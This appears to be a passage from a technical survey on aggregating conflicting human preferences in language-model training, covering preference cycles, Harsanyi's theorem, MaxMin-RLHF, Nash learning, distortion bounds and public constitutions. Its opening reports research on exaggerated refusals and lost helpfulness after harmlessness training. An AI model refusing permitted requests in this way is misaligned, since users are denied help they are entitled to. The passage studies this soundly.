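The evidence points more towards safety training as the cause of refusals. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on harmlessness alone, over 99 per cent of its responses counted as harmless, but its helpfulness score fell from 2.33 to −7.21. Because the training had a single objective, the result shows that a clear safety objective can make a model unhelpful even when it doesn't conflict with another objective. However, a low helpfulness score isn't a count of refusals, and developers rarely train on harmlessness alone. Li and colleagues attribute exaggerated caution in earlier systems to conflict between objectives. Both explanations could be true, because a developer who combines helpfulness and harmlessness must still decide how much weight to give safety.

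In Zhang and colleagues' sample from MultiPref, annotators disagreed more often about how to refuse than about whether to refuse. The choice between two kinds of refusal contributed to 20 per cent of disagreements, while the choice between complying and refusing contributed to 5 per cent. Some people prefer a refusal that corrects the user, and others prefer one that apologises or suggests professional help. These figures measure how people react to refusals, not why models refuse.

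The AI judge tended to reward compliance, and training on such verdicts would make refusals rarer. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should have complied, the complying response won 68 per cent of the judge's comparisons and lost 18 per cent. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 prompts that their method flagged as the most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. The choice between complying and refusing was at issue in 21 of them, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time.

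Disagreement can still lead to refusals through a developer's policy for handling it. Zhang and colleagues mention the option of refusing whenever any user believes the model should, which is the same as the veto rule for safety labels. Disagreement triggers the refusal in that case, but the developer chose refusal as the default. To separate the effects of disagreement from those of policy, an experimenter could train two models on the same prompts and safety rules, one with divided labels and one with unanimous labels, and compare how often each hedges or refuses.

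### Cycles in a model's own choices

A trained model might also show conflict by choosing inconsistently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes tests of seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: judging which joke is funnier, deciding whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations and comparing isotope half-lives. The models judged every pair several times, with four wordings of the question and the items in both orders.

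If a model had a single score for each item plus independent random noise, its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if it chose A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it would choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models broke this rule more than a single noisy ordering could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies persisted when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

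The researchers then assumed that each choice comes from one of up to five orderings, picked at random with fixed probabilities. Each ordering has its own Bradley–Terry scores and some chance of a random answer. This mixture usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering did. For human choices in the car dilemmas, an ordering that favoured children and pregnant women had 59 per cent of the weight, and one that favoured doctors and executives had 26 per cent. Gemma 4 31B's mixture had only one ordering on this task, which resembled the most heavily weighted human one. The model may therefore have kept only the most common human view, although the study didn't examine how its training might have caused this.

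The researchers suggest that models absorb conflicting perspectives from the millions of authors whose text they learn from, and from the many annotators whose feedback shapes them later. But they didn't test either explanation, for instance by comparing models before and after preference training. Their results also show that multiple orderings can arise without conflicting values. Several models needed more than one ordering to describe their answers about city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and forty-first in the main one. This looks like patchy knowledge rather than a dispute among annotators. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the components, and that correlated noise could produce similar patterns.

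Such a cycle also wouldn't show that the reward model was incoherent. Scores can't form a cycle among the responses to a single prompt, but here each comparison is a separate prompt. A reward model could score "the athlete" higher in one prompt, "the executive" in another and "the old woman" in a third, and its scores would still be consistent.

### Paralysis or overconfidence

Overconfidence is better documented than paralysis. Zhang and colleagues observed it in reward models and an AI judge, using pairs on which real annotators disagreed. The tilt towards high rewards can only widen the gaps that such a reward model produces. The evidence from trained policies is weaker, because Xiao and colleagues studied two small models and compared exact texts rather than opinions. Paralysis appears mostly in constructed examples such as balanced cycles and the problem with the circle. When researchers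 trained language models on conflicting objectives, the models' behaviour generally changed, and they often improved on both objectives.

The overconfident model doesn't always match the majority's preference. It may follow an accident of sampling, a conspicuous feature such as length, or a tendency of the reference policy that most annotators dislike. Paralysis may also be more common than published results suggest, since a model that preference training failed to change on some question looks the same as one that had nothing to learn. A developer could check by measuring how far the policy moved on prompts where annotators disagree and on prompts where they agree. If it moved much less where they disagree, the labels were probably cancelling out.

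## Choosing an aggregation rule and measuring what it costs

A developer who wants to give everyone the same model, knowing it won't satisfy them all, has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. They could add up everyone's satisfaction, or consider only whoever is worst off. If no response is clearly best, they could also have the model choose among several at random.

### Averages and Harsanyi's theorem

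The best-known argument for adding up satisfaction is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which suits language models because a policy is a lottery over responses. Harsanyi assumed that:

- each person judges a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the numbers they attach to its possible outcomes;
- the group also judges lotteries by expected utility, using numbers of its own;
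- if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

He proved that the group's utility for a response y must then be a weighted sum of the utilities of its m members:

W(y) = w₁u₁(y) + w₂u₂(y) + … + wₘuₘ(y) + constant

If the group must also prefer whatever everybody prefers, none of the weights needs to be negative.

The third assumption means that the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose between two lotteries. Each person's utility for this mixture is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group. The rule that combines individual utilities into the group's utility must therefore preserve halfway points, which means it must be a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

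Harsanyi's group avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. In the driving example, suppose each annotator values their favourite response at 1 and their last choice at 0. Second choices are worth 0.9 to annotator 1 (B), 0.5 to annotator 2 (C) and 0.2 to annotator 3 (A). With equal weights, B wins with a total of 1.9, against 1.5 for C and 1.2 for A. Majority preferences still form a cycle, but ranking the responses by their totals can't produce one.

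The theorem doesn't determine the weights, however. If annotator 3's utilities count double, C wins with 2.5. Equal weights are meaningful only if a unit of utility is the same for everyone, and Arrow denied that anyone could compare utilities between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen replied that whether such comparisons are needed depends on the purpose. Rankings alone may be enough for a vote, but a planner who wants to know which outcome is better for people may need to compare their welfare.

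A developer training a model for the public is doing some of both. If the developer refuses to compare people and instead puts everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, they assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. In the college-admissions example, a student who can't afford college without the Pell Grant would count the same as one who finds the subject dull.

Sen, and later John Weymark, also questioned whether Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare. These utilities represent how people choose between risky options, so two people who enjoy a response equally could have different utilities because one dislikes risk. The theorem would still hold, but the sum might not measure people's total satisfaction.

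### What comparisons reveal about the average

Even if utilities are comparable, the developer has to learn them from the labels, and Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine which response has the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that they would be enough only if each person's chance of choosing X rose linearly with the strength of their preference for it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that chance levels off as the preference gets stronger. A person who prefers X by 5 points chooses it 99.3 per cent of the time, and one who prefers it by 10 points chooses it 99.995 per cent of the time. Their labels are almost identical, although the second preference counts twice as much in the average.

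If everyone prefers X to Y by 0.41 points, X wins 60 per cent of comparisons. X also wins 60 per cent if three quarters of people prefer it by 1.39 points and the rest prefer Y by 10, but then Y's average score is about 1.5 points higher.

Asking each annotator a second question can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose people compare a short answer with a long one, and half the labels favour each. Perhaps nobody cares about length, or perhaps half the annotators strongly want short answers and half want long ones. If each person then compares a short and a long answer to another prompt, indifferent people will often switch, while people with strong preferences will choose the same length again.

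Halpern and colleagues describe two theoretical studies of this idea, both of which assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. A developer with one comparison per annotator can't tell which of two responses a more egalitarian objective should favour, but two comparisons per annotator are enough, under some mild conditions, to recover the full mix of preferences in the population and optimise any objective. Another study found that asking annotators to choose the best of three responses reveals nearly everything, under suitable conditions. Each choice provides two linked comparisons by the same person, because they preferred the chosen response to both of the others. How long someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

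These changes are inexpensive, but the developer must record who gave each label and decide how to interpret consistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who chooses the same way 95 per cent of the time has a preference of 2.9 points, and one who does so 75 per cent of the time has a preference of 1.1. If the second person cares just as much but reads less carefully, the average will give them less than half the influence of the first. Asking more questions can't show whether someone is careless or has a weak preference, because both produce the same labels.

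### Protecting the worst-off group

A high average can also conceal a group that does badly. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half. The table adds a response worth 5 to half and 1 to the rest, and gives the product and minimum for one person from each half:

| Value to each half | Average | Product | Minimum |
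|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 and 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The first two responses have the same average, but the product and the minimum both rank the equal one higher. The product ranks the third response first because a large enough gain for one half can make up for the other half's loss, which is never possible under the minimum.

The three objectives also require different comparisons between people. Doubling one person's utilities can change which response has the highest average, but not which has the highest product. Adding a constant to one person's utilities can change which response has the highest product, but not which has the highest average. Either change can affect which response has the highest minimum, so protecting the worst-off requires the most knowledge about how people's utilities compare.

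Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the minimum to groups of annotators. They first argue that a single reward model serves minorities badly. When a developer pools the labels, the result is an average of each group's preferences, weighted by its size. In a population split 80 to 20, the pooled preferences are four times as far from the minority's as from the majority's. The paper turns this into a lower bound for a linear reward:

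distance between the fitted weights and the group's own ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and D is an upper bound on the size of the responses' features. A second bound, on the trained policy, shows that a small or distinctive group must be served less well than it would be by a model trained for that group alone.

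The impossibility result that Chakraborty and colleagues state for RLHF with a single reward applies more broadly. If two groups would be best served by different models, any single model, including one trained by their own method, falls short of ideal for at least one of them. The useful part is that pooling makes the shortfall larger for smaller groups.

Their method has two stages. The first finds the groups:

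1. Start with several reward models, one for each expected group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the labels of its assigned annotators.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

In the second stage, the developer calculates the average reward that the current policy gives each group. They then update the policy to raise the lowest average, while keeping the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They repeat these two steps, checking each time which group is worst off.

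The experiments used language models that are now several generations old. In the first, 80 per cent of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training GPT-2 on a single reward made its reviews positive but longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. The two aims hardly conflict, so compromise was easy in this case.

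The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. The grouping stage sorted every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds. On one of three data sets, the single reward model and the policies trained with it performed as follows, with win rates measured against the original Tulu2-7B:

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
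|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the majority was twice the size of the minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. MaxMin-RLHF did at least as well for both groups as a single reward model trained on equal groups (the 1-to-1 baseline), and results on the other two data sets were similar. But each test used only 50 prompts, so chance could easily move a win rate by several points. The grouping stage also appears to have used data with equal numbers from each group, which favors MaxMin-RLHF in the comparison with the 10-to-1 baseline. The minority's win rate was 8 points higher with MaxMin-RLHF than with the 1-to-1 baseline on this data set, and 2 to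 3 points higher on the others.

A more basic difficulty is telling which group is worst off. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so all of one group's scores could be 10 points higher than another's without affecting the loss. That group would then look well served, and the algorithm might never choose it as the worst off. Developers have to set each group's zero point some other way, such as by scoring every group relative to the reference policy.

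Maximizing the lowest score can also fail to pick a response. If one group dislikes every possible response equally, no response raises the lowest score, so training gives the model no incentive to satisfy anyone else. Philosophers and economists often fix this by breaking such ties with the score of the next-worst-off group. A small group with extreme demands can still control the outcome, so how groups are defined matters a great deal.

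Later research has mostly changed how developers represent the groups. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a separate reward to each group, with groups defined by demographics or by patterns in the labels. They also describe a 2025 method that fits an ensemble of reward models to the pooled choices without sorting annotators into groups.

### Choosing by lottery

In the driving example, suppose each annotator values their first, second and third choices at 1, ½ and 0. Every response has the same average, so averaging can't choose between them. Always giving the same response leaves one annotator with 0. But if the model gives each response a third of the time, every annotator has an expected utility of ½, which is the most the worst-off annotator can get.

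Maximal lotteries reach the same mixture using only majorities. Germain Kreweras introduced them and Peter Fishburn later developed the theory. Let M(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(y) × q(z) × M(y, z) ≥ 0

summed over all pairs of responses. If we draw one response from p and one from q, annotators prefer the first at least as often as the second on average. At least one such lottery always exists, even when the majorities form a cycle.

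For three responses in a cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The three annotators produce equal margins, so A, B and C each get one third. Now suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.2, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.6. The probabilities are 0.4/1.2, 0.6/1.2 and 0.2/1.2, or one third for A, one half for B and one sixth for C. We can check this by pitting the lottery against each response:

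| Opponent | Expected margin for the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | ½ × (−0.2) + ⅙ × 0.6 = 0 |
| B | ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅙ × (−0.4) = 0 |
| C | ⅓ × (−0.6) + ½ × 0.4 = 0 |

(Annotators with consistent rankings can't produce margins quite this large, because the margins around a three-way cycle add up to at most 1. Halving all three gives a possible case with the same lottery.)

B gets the most weight because it beats C, which would otherwise be a strong reply to A. For the population Mishra described, the lottery picks A 50 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 10 per cent, while the Borda count ranks B first.

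The lottery always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one, so changing a few labels can make the result jump. In Mishra's population, A beats B by 55 to 45. As this majority shrinks towards an even split, with the other margins unchanged, A's probability rises to 56 per cent. Once B leads, however narrowly, it beats both rivals and the model gives it every time.

Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change how the lottery treats the alternatives, which is an advantage over the Borda count. Adding near-copies can still change it, however similar they are to the original.

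### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers can't list every possible response and solve for the lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, turns the problem into a game between two policies. The developer first trains a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. Each policy then tries to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. The target is

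max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

The best policy is the one that does best against its toughest opponent. Since it and its opponent have the same options, it wins at least half the time against any opponent. With a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, this policy is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers penalise both players for moving away from the reference policy, and they train the model against versions of itself.

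The preference model doesn't have to assign scores, so it can represent a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty, the solution is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise the policy must mix several responses. Under their assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows, so they argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences.

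This protects minorities only when the majorities form a cycle at the top. If X and Y are the only responses and 51 per cent of people prefer X, then X is the Condorcet winner and the model never gives Y. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with four responses, where one beats the others with between 51 and 53 per cent of the vote and the policy always chooses it. A developer who wants to represent minorities in proportion could instead have the model pick an annotator at random each time and give that person's favourite response. In Mishra's population, the model would then give A 30 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 25 per cent. Nash learning with a KL penalty may still give the minority's favourite some probability, but that would come from the reference policy rather than from the minority's votes.

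### What a random answer does for the user

A lottery may be fair to the annotators but not much help to the person asking a question. In the driving example, one family would receive a recommendation, another a list of considerations and a third a referral. The lottery leaves the cycle in place and only prevents the same side from losing every time.

The draw also doesn't depend on who is asking. A family that wants a direct recommendation gets one a third of the time, and so does a family that would rather not have one. Someone who dislikes the first answer can keep asking until they get a different one. Users seeking health or legal advice could reasonably object that their answer depended on chance.

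Harsanyi's theorem gives a more formal reason to doubt that mixing responses helps. The average utility of a mixture always lies between those of its best and worst responses, so a group that maximises a weighted sum never does better by mixing than by choosing the best response. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two people want incompatible things equally strongly, tossing a coin is better than giving one of them what they want, because it gives both a chance. Agreeing with Diamond means rejecting Harsanyi's assumption about how groups judge lotteries.

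Diamond's argument is strongest when many people share the results of repeated choices. If a model suggests names, recipes or story plots, variety across users is useful and nobody has to accept a single draw. The argument is weaker for the driving question, which a family may ask once and act on. Even there, a lottery is better than a fixed answer determined by an accident in the training data, but a response that all three annotators like would be better than either.

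### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most preferences probably contain a good deal of agreement along with any cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proposed a preference model that learns the two parts separately. It predicts the log-odds that people prefer y to z as

r(y) − r(z) + v(y) · W v(z)

The first part is an ordinary reward difference. In the second part, v(y) is a list of numbers describing response y, and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping y and z reverses its sign. This part can represent a cycle.

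The split rests on an earlier theorem about games. A response's reward is its average log-odds against all the responses, and the cyclic part is what remains of the log-odds after subtracting the differences in reward. In Mishra's population, the log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.85 for C over A. This gives rewards of 0.30 for B, −0.08 for C and −0.22 for A, which is the Borda order. The cyclic part adds 0.72 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. This is larger than any gap between the rewards, so a developer could see that the ranking leaves out a serious conflict. For the three driving annotators, the rewards are all zero and the log-odds are entirely cyclic.

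An earlier model used only the second part. With two numbers per response, we can picture the responses as points around a circle, where each one beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle, and nothing on the circle can beat all three because they never fit within half a turn. The model therefore can't represent the response about eyesight and recent accidents that every annotator ranks first. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single response. In their model, a response with a large enough reward can beat them all.

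The new model also uses less compute than one that processes responses in pairs. It processes each response once, so comparing eight responses takes eight passes instead of 28.

Huang and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which one response beat three others that formed a cycle. It identified the best response sooner than the earlier model and reached higher final accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer correct answers, the gains were small:

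| Base model | Ordinary scores | Best earlier cyclic model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The researchers emphasise the results on questions with several equally good answers, but the combined model gained only 1 percentage point there over the best alternative with either base model. The benchmark also isn't designed to contain cycles, so better scores on it don't show that the model has captured conflicts between people.

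They then trained language models by self-play that emphasises the rewards at first and introduces the cyclic part gradually. In round t, the method multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, an AI judge preferred the resulting model in 46.8 per cent of comparisons, and a model trained with ordinary scores and standard self-play in 40.9 per cent.

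The improvement is hard to attribute to better handling of cycles. The formula removes the cyclic part entirely in the first round and gives it only 42 per cent of its full weight in the third, the last one reported. Also, the proof that the method approaches the right policy applies to the average of the policies from many rounds, but the tests used policies from single rounds.

The separation is also incomplete. It requires the vectors v(y) to average to zero, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did not. In one trained model, each vector had a length of 1 and their average had a length of about 0.53, so the cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the ranking. A developer would have to correct for this before using the cyclic part to detect conflict.

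### Measuring the cost as distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, offer a way to compare these methods. They ask how much average satisfaction a developer could lose by learning from comparisons instead of knowing people's utilities. The distortion of a method is the worst-case value of

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

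A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the policy it produces provides half as much satisfaction as the best possible policy.

They let every person's utilities range from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry model. A person's chance of choosing y over z is σ(b × (u(y) − u(z))), where b measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. (The paper calls it β, but it isn't the tilt strength.) With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is

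(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

For large b this is about b/2. Without a KL constraint, RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of this number, and for large b it is at least about b, twice that of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. To see what these formulas mean, we can describe b by how often a person would choose a response worth 0 to them over one worth 1:

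| Chance of choosing the worst over the best | Nash learning | RLHF, proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 12.0 |

If that chance is 1 per cent, Nash learning always achieves at least 43 per cent of the best achievable average, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. For RLHF, the proven guarantee is only 18 per cent.

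The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. People make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. If everyone always chose the response they preferred, even when they preferred it only slightly, a label would contain no information about strength, and the distortion of the Borda count would be infinite.

If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning when there are many responses. Suppose 2.3 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. If a user choosing between a response they value at 1 and one they value at 0 picks the wrong one 1 per cent of the time, each response in any pair is chosen half the time overall. No method can then tell from the labels which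 response is special, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other.

The labels, rather than the preferences, cause the indecision here. Fitted scores would be equal, as they are for the driving cycle, even though one response is better on average. But the averages are only about 0.023 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is a ratio, so it can be high even when the developer has lost very little.

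The proof for Nash learning is short. Over the possible range of preferences, the Bradley–Terry curve lies between two sets of straight lines, and straight lines let us translate win rates into average utilities. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest average. Translating that fact into utilities gives

average utility of the best policy / average utility of the Nash policy ≤ steepest slope of the curve / its average slope

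and the right-hand side is the formula above. RLHF chooses the response that does best against the average opponent, so the proof has to compare it first with that opponent and then with the best response. Each comparison costs the same factor, which produces the square.

### What changes when the model must stay near the reference policy

Real training keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. Under this comparison, the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same, but the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with b.

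Suppose 96 per cent of people love response C, get a little from A and get nothing from B. The other 4 per cent want only B. With the same 1 per cent chance of mistakes, and A worth 0.22 to the large group, the figures are:

| Response | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 0.96 | |

If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model puts B slightly above A. This does no harm if the policy can give C, but it matters if the reference policy almost never gives C and the KL limit prevents the new policy from moving that far. The new policy is then limited mostly to A and B, and with a strong enough push towards high reward it will mostly give B. Its users get about a fifth of the satisfaction they could have had from A. Nash learning compares A and B directly and selects A, which wins 70 per cent of the time.

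The example depends on annotators mostly judging a response that the model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to common practice. They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't chosen independently. This could matter for public leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, that fit the same kind of score and deliberately show new and highly ranked models more often.

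The guarantee for Nash learning also holds with the usual KL penalty, but only relative to policies that stay as close to the reference policy as the trained one does. If a strong penalty keeps the model almost unchanged, the model can meet the guarantee and still serve people badly.

These results support Nash learning as a safer choice than RLHF when the developer wants a high average and has only anonymous comparisons. They don't establish that it would do better on real annotators' preferences, because they describe worst cases for one prompt at a time and don't cover generalisation to unseen responses. They also depend on the assumptions that everyone's utilities fit the same scale and that everyone is equally reliable. A high average can still leave a minority with nothing, so a developer who cares most about the worst-off group would need a different measure.

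## Narrower questions, written principles and several models

So far, developers have had to combine whatever rankings the annotators gave them, but they could change the question. People might find it easier to agree on one feature of a response than on the whole response, or on general principles than on particular cases. If a developer offers several models, people may not need to agree.

### Questions whose answers lie on a line

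With single-peaked preferences, each person likes an option less the further it lies along a line from their favourite. Preferences over tax rates are a common example. Majority votes over such preferences can't produce a cycle. Suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z, with Y in the middle, so that nobody ranks Y last. Anyone who prefers X to Y must then rank them X, Y, Z. If these people are a majority, X beats both Y and Z, so there is no cycle. The same argument applies if Z beats Y. If neither beats Y, there is no cycle either, because every option in a cycle loses to another.

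In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if we line up an odd number of people by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Suppose five annotators want answers of 50, 100, 150, 400 and 900 words. An answer of 150 words beats any shorter one, because three of them want at least 150 words, and any longer one, because three want at most 150. The annotator who wants 400 words gains nothing by asking for 2,000, because the median is still 150. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hervé Moulin with proving in 1980 that median rules of this kind escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

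The driving annotators' preferences aren't single-peaked in any order, because each response is somebody's last choice. Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that also prevents cycles. Any three options must include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The driving example fails this too, because each response is first for one annotator, second for another and last for the third.

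A few exceptions can be enough to bring back a cycle. Suppose 49 per cent of people hold annotator 1's ranking, 49 per cent annotator 2's and 2 per cent annotator 3's. With the responses in the order A, B, C, only the last 2 per cent break the pattern by ranking the middle response last. Yet A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49. However, this requires a near tie. If 2 per cent of people rank the middle response last, a cycle is possible only when some response beats the middle one by 52 to 48 or less.

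A developer might also try to remove a cycle by asking separate yes-or-no questions. Suppose they ask the three annotators whether the model should recommend an answer and whether it should refer the father to a doctor, and each annotator answers according to their favourite response. Two of the three say no to each question, which leaves the list of considerations. If the developer asks about the list and the referral instead, two of the three again say no to each, which leaves the recommendation. The response left out of the questions always wins, so narrow questions produce a clear objective here only because the choice of questions determines the winner.

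### Whether discussion helps

Several political theorists have suggested that discussion can make preferences single-peaked. People who talk an issue through may reach "meta-agreement", which means they see it as a matter of more or less of one thing, even if they still want different amounts. In the driving example, annotator 3 might come to see the question as how far the model should direct the family. They could still want the referral most but rank the list of considerations second, which would end the cycle.

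The evidence for the theory is limited. Deliberative opinion polls record people's preferences before and after group discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2013 study of such polls as consistent with the theory but says more empirical work is needed. Other philosophers have criticised the idea of meta-agreement itself.

Annotators usually work alone, so ordinary preference data can't show whether discussion would help them. Discussion would also make their mistakes less independent, and averaging out mistakes depends on that independence. If a few members persuade everyone else, the group's judgement may be no more reliable than theirs.

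### Voting on principles instead of responses

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to revise and compare responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but can't see why crowdworkers made thousands of separate choices. That is an advantage, but people who disagree about responses may also disagree about principles, and voting on principles can create its own problems.

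Suppose a user asks how to distil spirits at home. Three annotators vote on whether the request is lawful, whether lawful requests get full answers, and whether the model should answer this one in full. They all accept that the third claim holds exactly when the first two do:

| | The request is lawful | Lawful requests get full answers | Answer this in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
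| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general version the discursive dilemma.

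In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge only the last column, so here the model would learn not to answer in full. A constitution starts from the premises, so it would lead to a full answer. Replacing labels with a constitution can therefore change what a model does even if nobody's views change.

The pattern isn't rare. If 60 per cent of a large population accept each of two premises, and views on the two are independent, only 36 per cent accept both. If views on five premises are also independent, and each premise has 80 per cent support, only 33 per cent accept all five.

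### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. Suppose a group must judge two independent claims and a third that is true exactly when both are. No rule for combining the members' judgements can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgements;
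- the group's judgements are always consistent and complete;
- it treats all members equally;
- it decides every claim in the same way, looking only at who accepts that claim.

The last condition, called systematicity, is a stronger relative of Arrow's independence condition.

The distilling example is enough to prove the theorem for three annotators. Equal treatment and systematicity mean that the group's judgment on a claim depends only on how many annotators accept it. Two annotators accept that the request is lawful and one denies it. The group must accept either the claim or its denial, so it sides either with the majority in every two-to-one split or with the minority in every such split. If it sides with the majority, it accepts both premises and rejects the full answer, which is inconsistent. If it sides with the minority, it accepts the full answer and rejects both premises, which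 is also inconsistent.

Condorcet's paradox has the same structure. If the three claims are "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C", the driving annotators' votes match the table above with the rows for annotators 2 and 3 swapped. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows from a later generalisation of List and Pettit's result.

A group can avoid inconsistency by requiring a larger majority. If the largest set of claims that conflict only when taken all together contains three claims, accepting only claims with more than two thirds of the vote is enough. If that set contains ten, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and the group will leave many contested principles undecided.

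Another solution is to vote on the claims in a fixed order and let earlier decisions override later ones. In the distilling example, the group reaches a full answer if it votes on the premises first. If it votes on the conclusion second, it rejects whichever premise comes last. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on who sets the order.

### Constitutions and specifications with public input

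The largest published test of a public constitution comes from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After moderation removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries, 275 rules remained.

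The researchers didn't simply choose the most popular statements. They used voting patterns to divide the participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, and gave each statement the score

share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group would have had 82 per cent support overall but a score of only 0.5, so it would have been excluded. This score protects a minority much more than a simple majority vote would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

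Most statements were uncontroversial, and the two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The researchers trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. It also declined to give political opinions more often. These refusals probably followed the public's clear instruction to be impartial, though they could look like indecision.

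Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to decide what to do when the constitution's principles conflict. Two of the statements they supplied to start the discussion can conflict in this way. One was that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive, and the other was that it should not say racist or sexist things. A participant could reasonably agree with both without deciding how the model should respond to a request for a racist joke.

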